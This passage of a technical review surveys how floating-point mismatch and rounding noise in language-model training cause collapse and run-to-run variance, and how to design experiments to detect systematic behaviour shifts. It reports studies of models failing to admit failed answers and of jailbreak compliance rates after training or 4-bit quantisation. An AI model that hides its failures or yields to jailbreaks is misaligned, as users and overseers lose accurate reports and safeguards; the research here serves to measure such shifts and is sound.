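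Qi and colleagues describe a separate problem, the deployment gap. Even with a perfectly corrected gradient, training maximises the reward for answers from the training engine, but users get answers from the rollout engine, where different weights might do better. As evidence, they report that the stable BF16 run scored 34% on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, compared with 39% for FP16. But the BF16 run also discarded some of its answers and learned more slowly, so this comparison doesn't isolate the deployment gap. Scoring the same trained weights in both engines would measure it directly.

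### Engines that match exactly

Zhong and colleagues built a rollout engine, VeXact, whose token probabilities match the training engine's exactly. They compared it with vLLM using REINFORCE, a simple algorithm that makes one update per batch. With vLLM, the reward of a 30-billion-weight mixture-of-experts model began to fall after step 280, from 0.574 to 0.255, and its score on AIME 2024 fell from 29% to 7%. With VeXact, the reward rose to 0.753 and the score to 53%. Since the runs differed only in how the rollout engine calculated probabilities, the mismatch between vLLM and the training engine must have caused the decline.

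GRPO limits how far a token's probability can move while the program makes several updates on one batch. This doesn't correct the mismatch, because the program usually measures the movement from the training engine's own earlier probability. In a 1.7-billion-weight model, GRPO with VeXact kept the reward near 0.93. With vLLM, the reward fell from 0.87 to about 0.40 over the first 650 steps, partly recovered, then dropped almost to zero. During the first 700 steps, the usual estimate of how far the model had moved was nearly the same as with VeXact, so a developer watching it would have had no warning. Measuring the movement from the rollout engine's probability instead avoided the final collapse, but the reward still fell to about 0.4.

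### Rounding in the same places

Ke and colleagues found that the engines don't have to agree exactly. Both engines can use BF16 and still round at different points in a calculation. For example, a program computing (1 + 0.003) − 1 gets 0 if it rounds the sum to BF16 before subtracting, but about 0.003 if it keeps the sum in FP32 until the end.

Compiling a model makes it round less often, because it merges several operations into one and keeps the intermediate results in FP32. Ke and colleagues trained DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B with each engine either compiled or uncompiled. Training was stable when both engines were compiled or both were uncompiled, and collapsed when only one was compiled. With an uncompiled training engine, switching the rollout engine from compiled to uncompiled restored stability even though the rollout engine then rounded more often, so agreement between the engines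 mattered more than precision.

They then trained four models with 1.5 to 8 billion weights and made the training engine round in the same places as vLLM in three parts of the network. All four models collapsed with the default settings, and none did with the change. Changing only the calculations that encode each token's position also prevented collapse. But in the three models where they measured it, this smaller change reduced the divergence per token by only 22%, 3% and 9%, so the average size of the mismatch is a poor guide to the harm it does.

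One possible reason is that some rounding errors don't average out. In the affected parts, intermediate values tend to fall at particular positions between neighbouring BF16 numbers, so the errors aren't spread evenly. But this pattern was strongest in a part that didn't need changing to prevent the collapse, so it can't be the whole explanation.

### FP8 and shared engines

In *FP8-RL*, Qiu, Yu and colleagues (2026) at NVIDIA tested rollouts in FP8, which make generation faster. With BF16 training, FP8 rollouts made an 8-billion-parameter model less accurate, but token weights capped at 2 restored accuracy to the BF16 level. With a 30-billion-parameter mixture-of-experts model, a long run using the same correction crashed at around step 700. When the training engine also used FP8, the run stayed close to the all-BF16 run. Less precise training arithmetic gave a better result here, apparently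 because the two engines agreed more closely.

FP8 training can also fail because gradients are too large for the number format. When Qiu and colleagues used E4M3 for gradients as well as for the forward pass, many gradients in the expert layers exceeded its range, and training collapsed after about 500 steps. Training remained stable when they used E5M2, which has a wider range, for the gradients.

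Developers can also use one engine for both training and generation. *Avalon-M1* (2026) describes a system in which both share one set of weights and calculate the final logits in FP32, and training reuses the experts selected during generation. A small gap remains between the two because some calculations still use different code.

### Is the learning rate to blame?

Zhang and colleagues argue that the instability is an optimisation problem. They trained Qwen3-4B-Base on mathematics problems with a learning rate of 10^-6. At around step 300, accuracy collapsed and the gap between the engines grew. The gradients had been getting larger, although they should shrink as the model fits the training problems. Zhang and colleagues infer from this that noise increasingly dominated the gradients. With a learning rate of 10^-7, the gap stayed small and the run didn't collapse.

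Switching to FP16 at the original learning rate did not prevent the collapse. Repeatedly halving the learning rate, on a schedule based on when the model's answers suddenly became longer, worked in both formats. Zhang and colleagues suggest that large updates move the weights into regions where the loss is sharply curved, which amplifies rounding differences, but they didn't test this.

Zhong and colleagues, and Ke and colleagues, prevented the collapse by changing only how the engines calculate. If the learning rate alone were to blame, training would still have collapsed with matching engines, so the mismatch was necessary for the collapses in those two studies. Ke and colleagues used the same 4-billion-weight model and learning rate as Zhang and colleagues, though with different problems.

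The two explanations are compatible if there is a feedback loop in which the mismatch biases the updates and the updates move the weights to where the engines disagree more. Either matching the engines or taking smaller steps could break the loop. Qi and colleagues also saw the mismatch grow before every collapse. Li and colleagues found it roughly constant over 40 steps, but the growth may take longer. The FP16 collapse remains unexplained. The remaining mismatch may have been enough to cause it. Repeating that run with identical engines would test this.

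As with the biased gradients in attention, a lower learning rate doesn't remove the bias, because it shrinks the bias and the useful part of each update by the same factor. It does reduce the damage from the random part, whose effect on the expected reward shrinks with the square of the learning rate. A run could therefore become stable and still have the same bias relative to its progress.

### Bias in runs that don't collapse

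Li and colleagues looked for such a bias in short runs. They trained Qwen3-0.6B for 40 steps on Countdown, a puzzle in which the model combines given numbers to reach a target. Training used BF16, and rollouts used either BF16 or FP8, with three runs per setting. They then measured how much the final models' predictions differed from those of models trained with BF16 rollouts. The differences in the table are scaled so that 1 is the average difference between two independent runs with BF16 rollouts.

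| Rollouts and correction | Difference at step 20 | Difference at step 40 | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| BF16 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 46.5% |
| FP8, none | 1.59 | 12.7 | 26.4% |
| FP8, truncated token weights | 0.43 | 0.74 | 43.2% |
| FP8, drift removed | 0.53 | 0.80 | 46.5% |

Without a correction, the models ended up almost 13 times as far from the BF16 runs as those runs were from each other. Removing the drift, a systematic term in the average update, brought the difference back to the normal level. This is good evidence of a systematic shift rather than just wider scatter.

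The kind of shift is less clear, because the uncorrected models were also much less accurate, though still well above the 8.2% before training. They may have been learning more slowly or starting to deteriorate rather than heading towards a different solution. The BF16 runs also used two different engines, so the experiment measures the effect of FP8 rollouts, not the effect of the mismatch between engines in ordinary BF16 training.

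These studies show that mismatch can cause collapse, slower learning and lower rewards. None reports a stable run that earned the normal reward but ended with different aims, such as a different willingness to deceive or to refuse requests. They tracked rewards, accuracy on mathematics and other benchmarks, and token probabilities, all measures that could easily miss such a change. To test for it directly, researchers could train several models with matching engines and several with mismatched ones, stop both groups at the same reward, and compare their behaviour on tasks unrelated to the training problems.

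## Random differences between runs, and how to detect a systematic one

Such a comparison needs several models in each group to distinguish a shift in the average from random variation. Two runs of the same recipe can behave very differently by chance, and numerical noise alone can cause this, even if the rounding has no bias.

### How a last-digit difference grows

Summers and Dinneen's single-bit experiment, mentioned earlier, comes from *Nondeterminism and Instability in Neural Network Optimization* (2021). In both image classification and language modelling, changing the last bit of one randomly chosen first-layer weight made the models' performance vary about as much as any other source of randomness did.

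A simple calculation shows how this can happen. Let e be the difference between two runs in one weight, and a the curvature of the loss in that direction. After one step of gradient descent with learning rate η, the difference is

eₜ₊₁ ≈ (1 − ηa)eₜ.

If the loss curves gently upwards, the factor is between 0 and 1 and the difference between the runs shrinks. If it curves downwards, a is negative and the difference grows. The difference also grows if ηa is above 2, because each step then overshoots the minimum and ends farther from it than it started.

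Suppose the relative difference between two runs grows by 1% per step. If it starts at 2^-24, the unit roundoff of FP32, it reaches 1 after about 1,700 steps, compared with about 560 steps if it starts at 2^-8, the unit roundoff of BF16. More precise arithmetic therefore delays the divergence but doesn't prevent it.

Real growth is less steady, and in 2022 *Surprising Instabilities in Training Deep Networks and a Theoretical Analysis* traced it to particular training steps and parts of the weights. For a network with one convolutional layer, the analysis found that training is stable only when the learning rate and weight decay meet certain conditions. The paper also reports that last-bit errors can make test accuracy vary about as much as the randomness of stochastic gradient descent.

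### A wider spread is not a shifted average

In *Randomness in Neural Network Training* (2022), Zhuang, Zhang and colleagues separated numerical noise, which comes from hardware and software, from the randomness that developers add on purpose, such as random initial weights and shuffled data. They trained ResNet-50 on ImageNet five times with both kinds of randomness and five times with each kind alone. The average accuracy was 76.58% with both kinds (standard deviation 0.10 points), 76.61% with only the deliberate kind (0.10 points) and 76.60% with only numerical noise (0.05 points).

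The noise hardly changed the average but affected some groups more than others. In a test on celebrity photographs, results for men and older people varied disproportionately between runs. These groups had few positive examples of the attribute the network had to recognise. Only 1,387 photographs showed a man with the attribute, while 22,880 showed a woman with it.

Part of this follows from group size. If predictions for different photographs changed independently between runs, the spread of a group's error rate would shrink with the square root of the number of photographs in the group. A group with a sixteenth as many photographs would have four times the spread, even if its individual predictions were just as stable.

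Zhuang and colleagues say that the noise can amplify model bias, but they measured variance. If a group's error rate is 8% in half the runs and 12% in the other half, the average is 10%, the same as if every run had given 10%. The slower learning of rare facts in 4-bit training is a different kind of result, because the average over several seeds changed. Variance between runs still matters to anyone who releases a single model, since that model could be one of the worse ones.

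### Deterministic training

A developer can remove the uncontrolled part of the noise by making the computer add numbers in the same order every time. Zhuang and colleagues found that this increased training time by up to 746% on the GPUs they tested. The slowdown has since shrunk. Yang and colleagues brought 19 of 27 GPU programs that add numbers in a fixed order to within 10% of the speed of the unrestricted versions.

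They also describe how DeepSeek made the whole training process of its V4 model deterministic. The company replaced NVIDIA's matrix library with its own, because NVIDIA's uses different methods for different batch sizes. In the backward pass, each processor on the chip collects its sums in a separate buffer, and the program adds the buffers in a fixed order.

Deterministic training lets researchers replay a run exactly and change one thing at a time. But a deterministic run is only one of the many results that slightly different arithmetic could have produced, so comparing one deterministic FP8 run with one deterministic BF16 run can't separate the effect of the format from chance.

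### A behaviour that depends on the batch split

Feng, Goodman and colleagues (2026), in *When Do Models Admit They Are Wrong?*, measured how numerical noise affects whether a model admits failure. They used Countdown, the number puzzle from the FP8 rollout experiment in the previous section. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small language model, on 865 correct solutions and 135 attempts that ended with an admission of failure. They then trained it for 300 steps of reinforcement learning, which rewarded correct solutions but not admissions.

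Each training step used 32 answers. A GPU can process them all at once or in smaller groups, adding up the gradients at the end. How the answers are grouped makes no difference in exact arithmetic, but in floating point it changes the order of the additions and therefore the rounding. With identical starting weights, a different grouping changed a single update by about 2%.

Feng and colleagues trained models with six different splits, using the same seed and data. They tested each model 24 times on each of 20 puzzles. The disclosure rate is the share of failed attempts in which the model admits failure.

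| Answers per group | Disclosure rate | Solve rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.186 | 0.463 |
| 2 | 0.519 | 0.354 |
| 4 | 0.836 | 0.435 |
| 8 | 0.787 | 0.412 |
| 16 | 0.848 | 0.365 |
| 32 | 0.644 | 0.327 |

As a control, they replayed one configuration five times across two machines. All five replays matched the original bit for bit, so the differences in the table come from the splits, not uncontrolled randomness. Changing the GPU model also had a large effect. The disclosure rate was 0.787 on a B200 and 0.204 on an H200, at similar solve rates.

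Small errors have an extra way to grow in reinforcement learning because the model generates its own training data. With different splits, the first batch of answers was still identical. But once the weights differ slightly, a tiny change in a probability can change one sampled word, and from then on the runs train on different text.

These results show that disclosure is very sensitive to rounding, but they don't show that any split raises or lowers it on average. The model trained on one answer at a time admitted failure least often, but that could be specific to this seed. Across the table, disclosure tends to rise with group size (a rank correlation of 0.6), but six values in random order would produce a correlation at least that strong, positive or negative, about a quarter of the time. Detecting a systematic effect would require training with many seeds for each split.

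### Twenty repeated runs

Feng and colleagues repeated the training with 20 seeds, using the same split each time. Final disclosure rates ranged from 0.257 to 0.903, but solve rates ranged only from 0.340 to 0.490. The standard deviation was 0.185 for disclosure and 0.047 for solving, a ratio of 3.9.

| Training step | Average disclosure rate | Standard deviation between runs |
|---|---|---|
| 15 | 0.691 | 0.061 |
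| 60 | 0.708 | 0.095 |
| 150 | 0.666 | 0.139 |
| 300 | 0.628 | 0.185 |

The spread tripled, but the average fell only 0.049 from the rate of 0.677 before reinforcement learning, with a standard error of about 0.041. Half the runs ended above the starting rate and half below it. Training clearly made the models diverge, but 20 runs are too few to tell whether it also made them admit failure less often on average.

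The runs can also diverge late. Feng and colleagues saved the complete state of a run at step 150 and continued it ten times, changing only the random sampling of later answers. In the most extreme of eight such tests, the final rates ranged from 0.112 to 0.880.

The same pattern appeared in OLMo-2-1B, a model from another developer, and on a task of finding the shortest path through a grid. In a 7-billion-weight model, disclosure also varied widely, but so did the solve rate. The large spread didn't appear with PPO, another training algorithm, where the eight runs stayed between 0.673 and 0.814, or in small tests on some other models.

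### Weakly specified behaviour varies most

To check whether admitting failure is a special case, Feng and colleagues repeated the experiment with a phrase that has nothing to do with failure. They added "Thanks for the question." to half of the fine-tuning examples, regardless of whether the answer was correct. Before reinforcement learning, the model used the phrase in 49% of its answers. Afterward, the rate ranged from 0 to 90% across the 20 runs.

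They then tied the same phrase to a rule. Each prompt ended with one of two markers, and the fine-tuning examples included the phrase only with the first. After reinforcement learning, 19 of the 20 runs followed the rule perfectly, and the other followed it more than 99% of the time. The reward ignored the phrase in both experiments, but use of the phrase varied less between runs when the fine-tuning examples clearly specified when it should occur.

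This resembles a weight moving along a flat part of the loss, where no gradient pulls it back. If the comparison holds, a weak rounding bias would most easily shift the behaviours that training hardly constrains, but the shift would also be hardest to test for there because those behaviours have the largest random spread.

Feng and colleagues reduced the spread by penalising movement away from the starting model, but only on wrong answers that were properly formatted. In 20 matched pairs of runs, the penalty cut the standard deviation of the disclosure rate from 0.189 to 0.089. It also lowered the solve rate by 0.06. Slower learning explains part of the smaller spread, since unpenalised models with a similar solve rate had a standard deviation of 0.139.

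In the 7-billion-weight model, the penalty reduced the standard deviation from 0.281 to 0.090 and raised the solve rate by 0.07. It also raised the average disclosure rate from 0.32 to 0.80. With 19 runs per group, this increase in disclosure is about seven times its standard error, so the penalty clearly caused a systematic shift as well as reducing the spread.

### Rerunning pretraining with the same seed

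In reinforcement learning, sampled answers can amplify numerical noise. Pretraining uses a fixed text, but Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026) found in *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* that the noise can still affect behaviour there. A jailbreak is a prompt designed to get a model to answer a harmful request it would normally refuse. They gave the same safety training to 150 models, each with a billion weights, and tested them on 3,212 jailbreaks. For each pair of models, they calculated how strongly the non-refusal rates correlated across prompts.

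They also pretrained one of the models twice more with its original seed, so the initial weights and data order were identical. The two reruns differed from each other only through nondeterministic GPU arithmetic. They differed from the original run in hardware and software as well.

| What the two models share | Correlation |
|---|---|
| The same pretraining run | 0.985 |
| The same seed and data, but separate runs | 0.844 |
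| The same data, with different seeds | 0.814 |

Repeating a run with the same seed lowers the correlation by 0.141, compared with 0.171 for a new seed, so numerical differences caused about 80% as much divergence as changing the seed. Two reruns on the same hardware had a correlation of only 0.851, so moving to different hardware isn't the main reason runs diverge. Sharing only the initial weights or only the data order didn't detectably raise the correlation. The exact percentage is uncertain because these figures come from reruns of a single seed.

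A model trained in FP8 and one trained in BF16 would probably fail on different jailbreaks, but so would two BF16 models. The average rate of non-refusal is a better measure of a systematic shift than the list of jailbreaks that succeed. This rate also varies by chance, with a standard deviation of about 3.4 percentage points between models trained on the same data.

### How many runs a test needs

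Suppose a researcher trains n models in each of two formats, and results within each format have a standard deviation SD. The difference between the two averages has a standard error of SD√(2/n). To detect a true shift d with 80% probability at the usual 5% significance level, d must be about 2.8 standard errors. This gives

n ≈ 2 × 2.8² × SD²/d² ≈ 16 SD²/d².

The table applies this formula to the standard deviations that Feng and colleagues measured. (For groups of fewer than about ten, one should add a run or two.)

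| Measure | SD | Runs per format for a shift of 0.10 | For a shift of 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solve rate, 1.5B model | 0.047 | 4 | 14 |
| Disclosure rate, 1.5B model | 0.185 | 55 | 219 |
| Disclosure rate, 7B model | 0.281 | 126 | 505 |

An experiment with four or five runs per format could therefore find a shift of 0.10 in the solve rate but would usually miss an equally large shift in disclosure. An experiment with 20 runs per format could reliably detect a shift in the 1.5B model's disclosure only if the shift were about 0.17 or larger.

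Testing each model on more puzzles would hardly help. Feng and colleagues estimate that the limited number of answers contributes a standard deviation of about 0.027. Removing this would only reduce the total standard deviation from 0.185 to 0.183, because nearly all the variation is between models.

A better measure can help more. The main disclosure test searches for a fixed list of phrases. When Feng and colleagues also counted other ways of admitting failure, the standard deviation fell to 0.113, which would reduce the number of runs needed from 55 to about 20. The broader measure might also respond differently to a change in precision, so a researcher should choose which measure to use before seeing the results.

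A change in the spread of results is hard to detect. If the results are roughly normally distributed, 20 runs per format are enough only when one standard deviation is nearly twice the other.

### Pairing runs

Researchers often need fewer runs if they use each seed once in each format and compare the paired results. If the paired results have a correlation of ρ, researchers need about 16(1 − ρ)SD²/d² pairs. With ρ = 0.8, 11 pairs would be enough, compared with 55 if the results were uncorrelated.

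Numerical divergence can destroy this correlation. Disclosure rates across the six splits with one seed had a standard deviation of 0.25, compared with 0.185 across 20 different seeds, so sharing a seed doesn't seem to have made the models more alike. Pairing takes no extra compute and may help with measures that vary less, but it isn't a reliable substitute for repeated runs.

Starting both formats from the same saved state is more promising. Across the eight tests in which Feng and colleagues continued runs from saved states, the median standard deviation was 0.10, although half of those tests measured a neutral sentence instead of an admission. With that much variation, detecting a shift of 0.10 takes about 16 runs per format. But this method only measures the effect of rounding after the saved state, and that effect could differ between starting states, so the researcher should use several.

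Very small experiments can't give convincing results, even if all their pairs differ in the same direction. With no true effect, five pairs would all agree one time in 16. Six pairs would do so one time in 32, which is below the 5% threshold.

Verma (2026), in *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, reports that the ranking of results changed when an evaluation grew from 36 samples to 500. Verma also found that an apparent fundamental limit of FP8 training was an implementation detail. Running more seeds would not have exposed that mistake, because every run with the same faulty implementation can fail in the same way.

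### Separating the pattern of an error from its size

Even a clear difference between formats doesn't show which property of the rounding caused it. Kaya (2026), in *Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?*, addressed this problem for models whose weights are rounded after training. For each weight matrix W, let E be the error from rounding it to 4 bits. Kaya compared the rounded model W + E with several artificial versions:

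- the mirror image, W − E, in which every error has the opposite sign;
- versions with the same errors shuffled within groups of 64 weights;
- versions with random Gaussian errors of the same size;
- versions with half or twice the real error.

As a check, three models with 3 to 4 billion weights were also rounded to 8 bits. This changed the judged outcome for 3 to 10% of prompts in one of the tests, but didn't significantly change the overall rate. Looking only at individual prompts would therefore have suggested an effect that didn't appear in the overall rate.

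Rounding Llama-3.2-3B to 4 bits reduced the share of jailbreak prompts it complied with from 45.0% to 34.8%. The rounded model also refused harmless requests in a similar style more often, so the drop doesn't simply mean it became safer. The table gives the change in percentage points for each version, with 95% confidence intervals where Kaya reports them.

| Version of Llama-3.2-3B | Change in compliance |
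|---|---|
| Real 4-bit error | −10.3 [−14.0, −6.2] |
| Half the real error | −5.8 |
| Mirror image | +3.7 [−0.2, +7.8] |
| Average of six shuffled or random errors | −1.1 [−4.0, +1.8] |

Random errors of the same size had little effect on average, so the specific pattern of the rounding error seems to matter. But there were only six random versions, and two of the three shuffled ones lowered compliance by 6 to 7 points. A small change in loss also doesn't rule out a change in behaviour. The version with half the real error behaved clearly differently, although its loss on ordinary replies rose by only 0.005 per token.

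In Qwen2.5-3B, 4-bit rounding shifted behaviour the other way. When Kaya supplied the first few words of a compliant reply, the rounded model continued into harmful content 6.2 points more often. Qwen3-4B showed no significant change. Each result comes from one rounding error in one trained model, so none shows a systematic shift over many training runs.

### Applying this design to training

The mirror image would be particularly useful during training because it could distinguish biased rounding from zero-mean errors that a later step turns into a bias. Mirroring reverses every error in the gradient but doesn't change the σ² that the errors add to Adam's average of squared gradients.

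Mirroring the numerical errors, or flipping their signs, generally reverses the effect of their bias but not the effect of their variance. Half the difference between the real and mirrored results therefore gives the effect of bias, and half their sum, with both measured relative to exact arithmetic, gives the effect of variance. For Llama-3.2-3B, these effects are −7.0 and −3.3 points, respectively. In the attention failure that Qiu and Yao studied, mirrored errors should at first push the query matrix in the opposite direction, but a penalty from zero-mean noise should stay the same.

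A training experiment could use five groups, each with many seeds:

| Group | Purpose |
|---|---|
| High precision | baseline |
| High precision with a different batch split | checks that the method finds no shift from a change expected to be harmless on average |
| Low precision | measures the total effect of the format |
| High precision with random zero-mean errors of the same size | measures the effect of noise without rounding bias |
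| High precision with mirrored rounding errors | tests whether the effect changes sign |

For the last group, the computer would calculate both the exact value x and the rounded value Q(x), then use 2x − Q(x). This would be slow, because software would have to emulate the low-precision format. The separation would also become less exact as the runs drift apart and start to round different numbers.

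The researcher should compare the groups at the same solve rate or loss as well as after the same number of steps, because a format that only slows learning could otherwise seem to change behaviour. Besides the loss, they should measure weakly specified behaviours such as admitting failure, refusing requests and following instructions that don't affect the reward. They should also choose a few main measures in advance, because testing 20 unaffected behaviours at the 5% level would produce, on average, one apparent shift by chance.

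Lu and Zhang's experiments are the closest to this design among the training studies. They used several seeds and artificial noise of matched size, but measured recall of facts rather than behaviour. Feng and colleagues measured behaviour across repeated runs but did not compare number formats. Kaya tested behaviour with matched errors, but only after training. It is unclear whether anyone has combined these methods to test how training precision affects behaviour.
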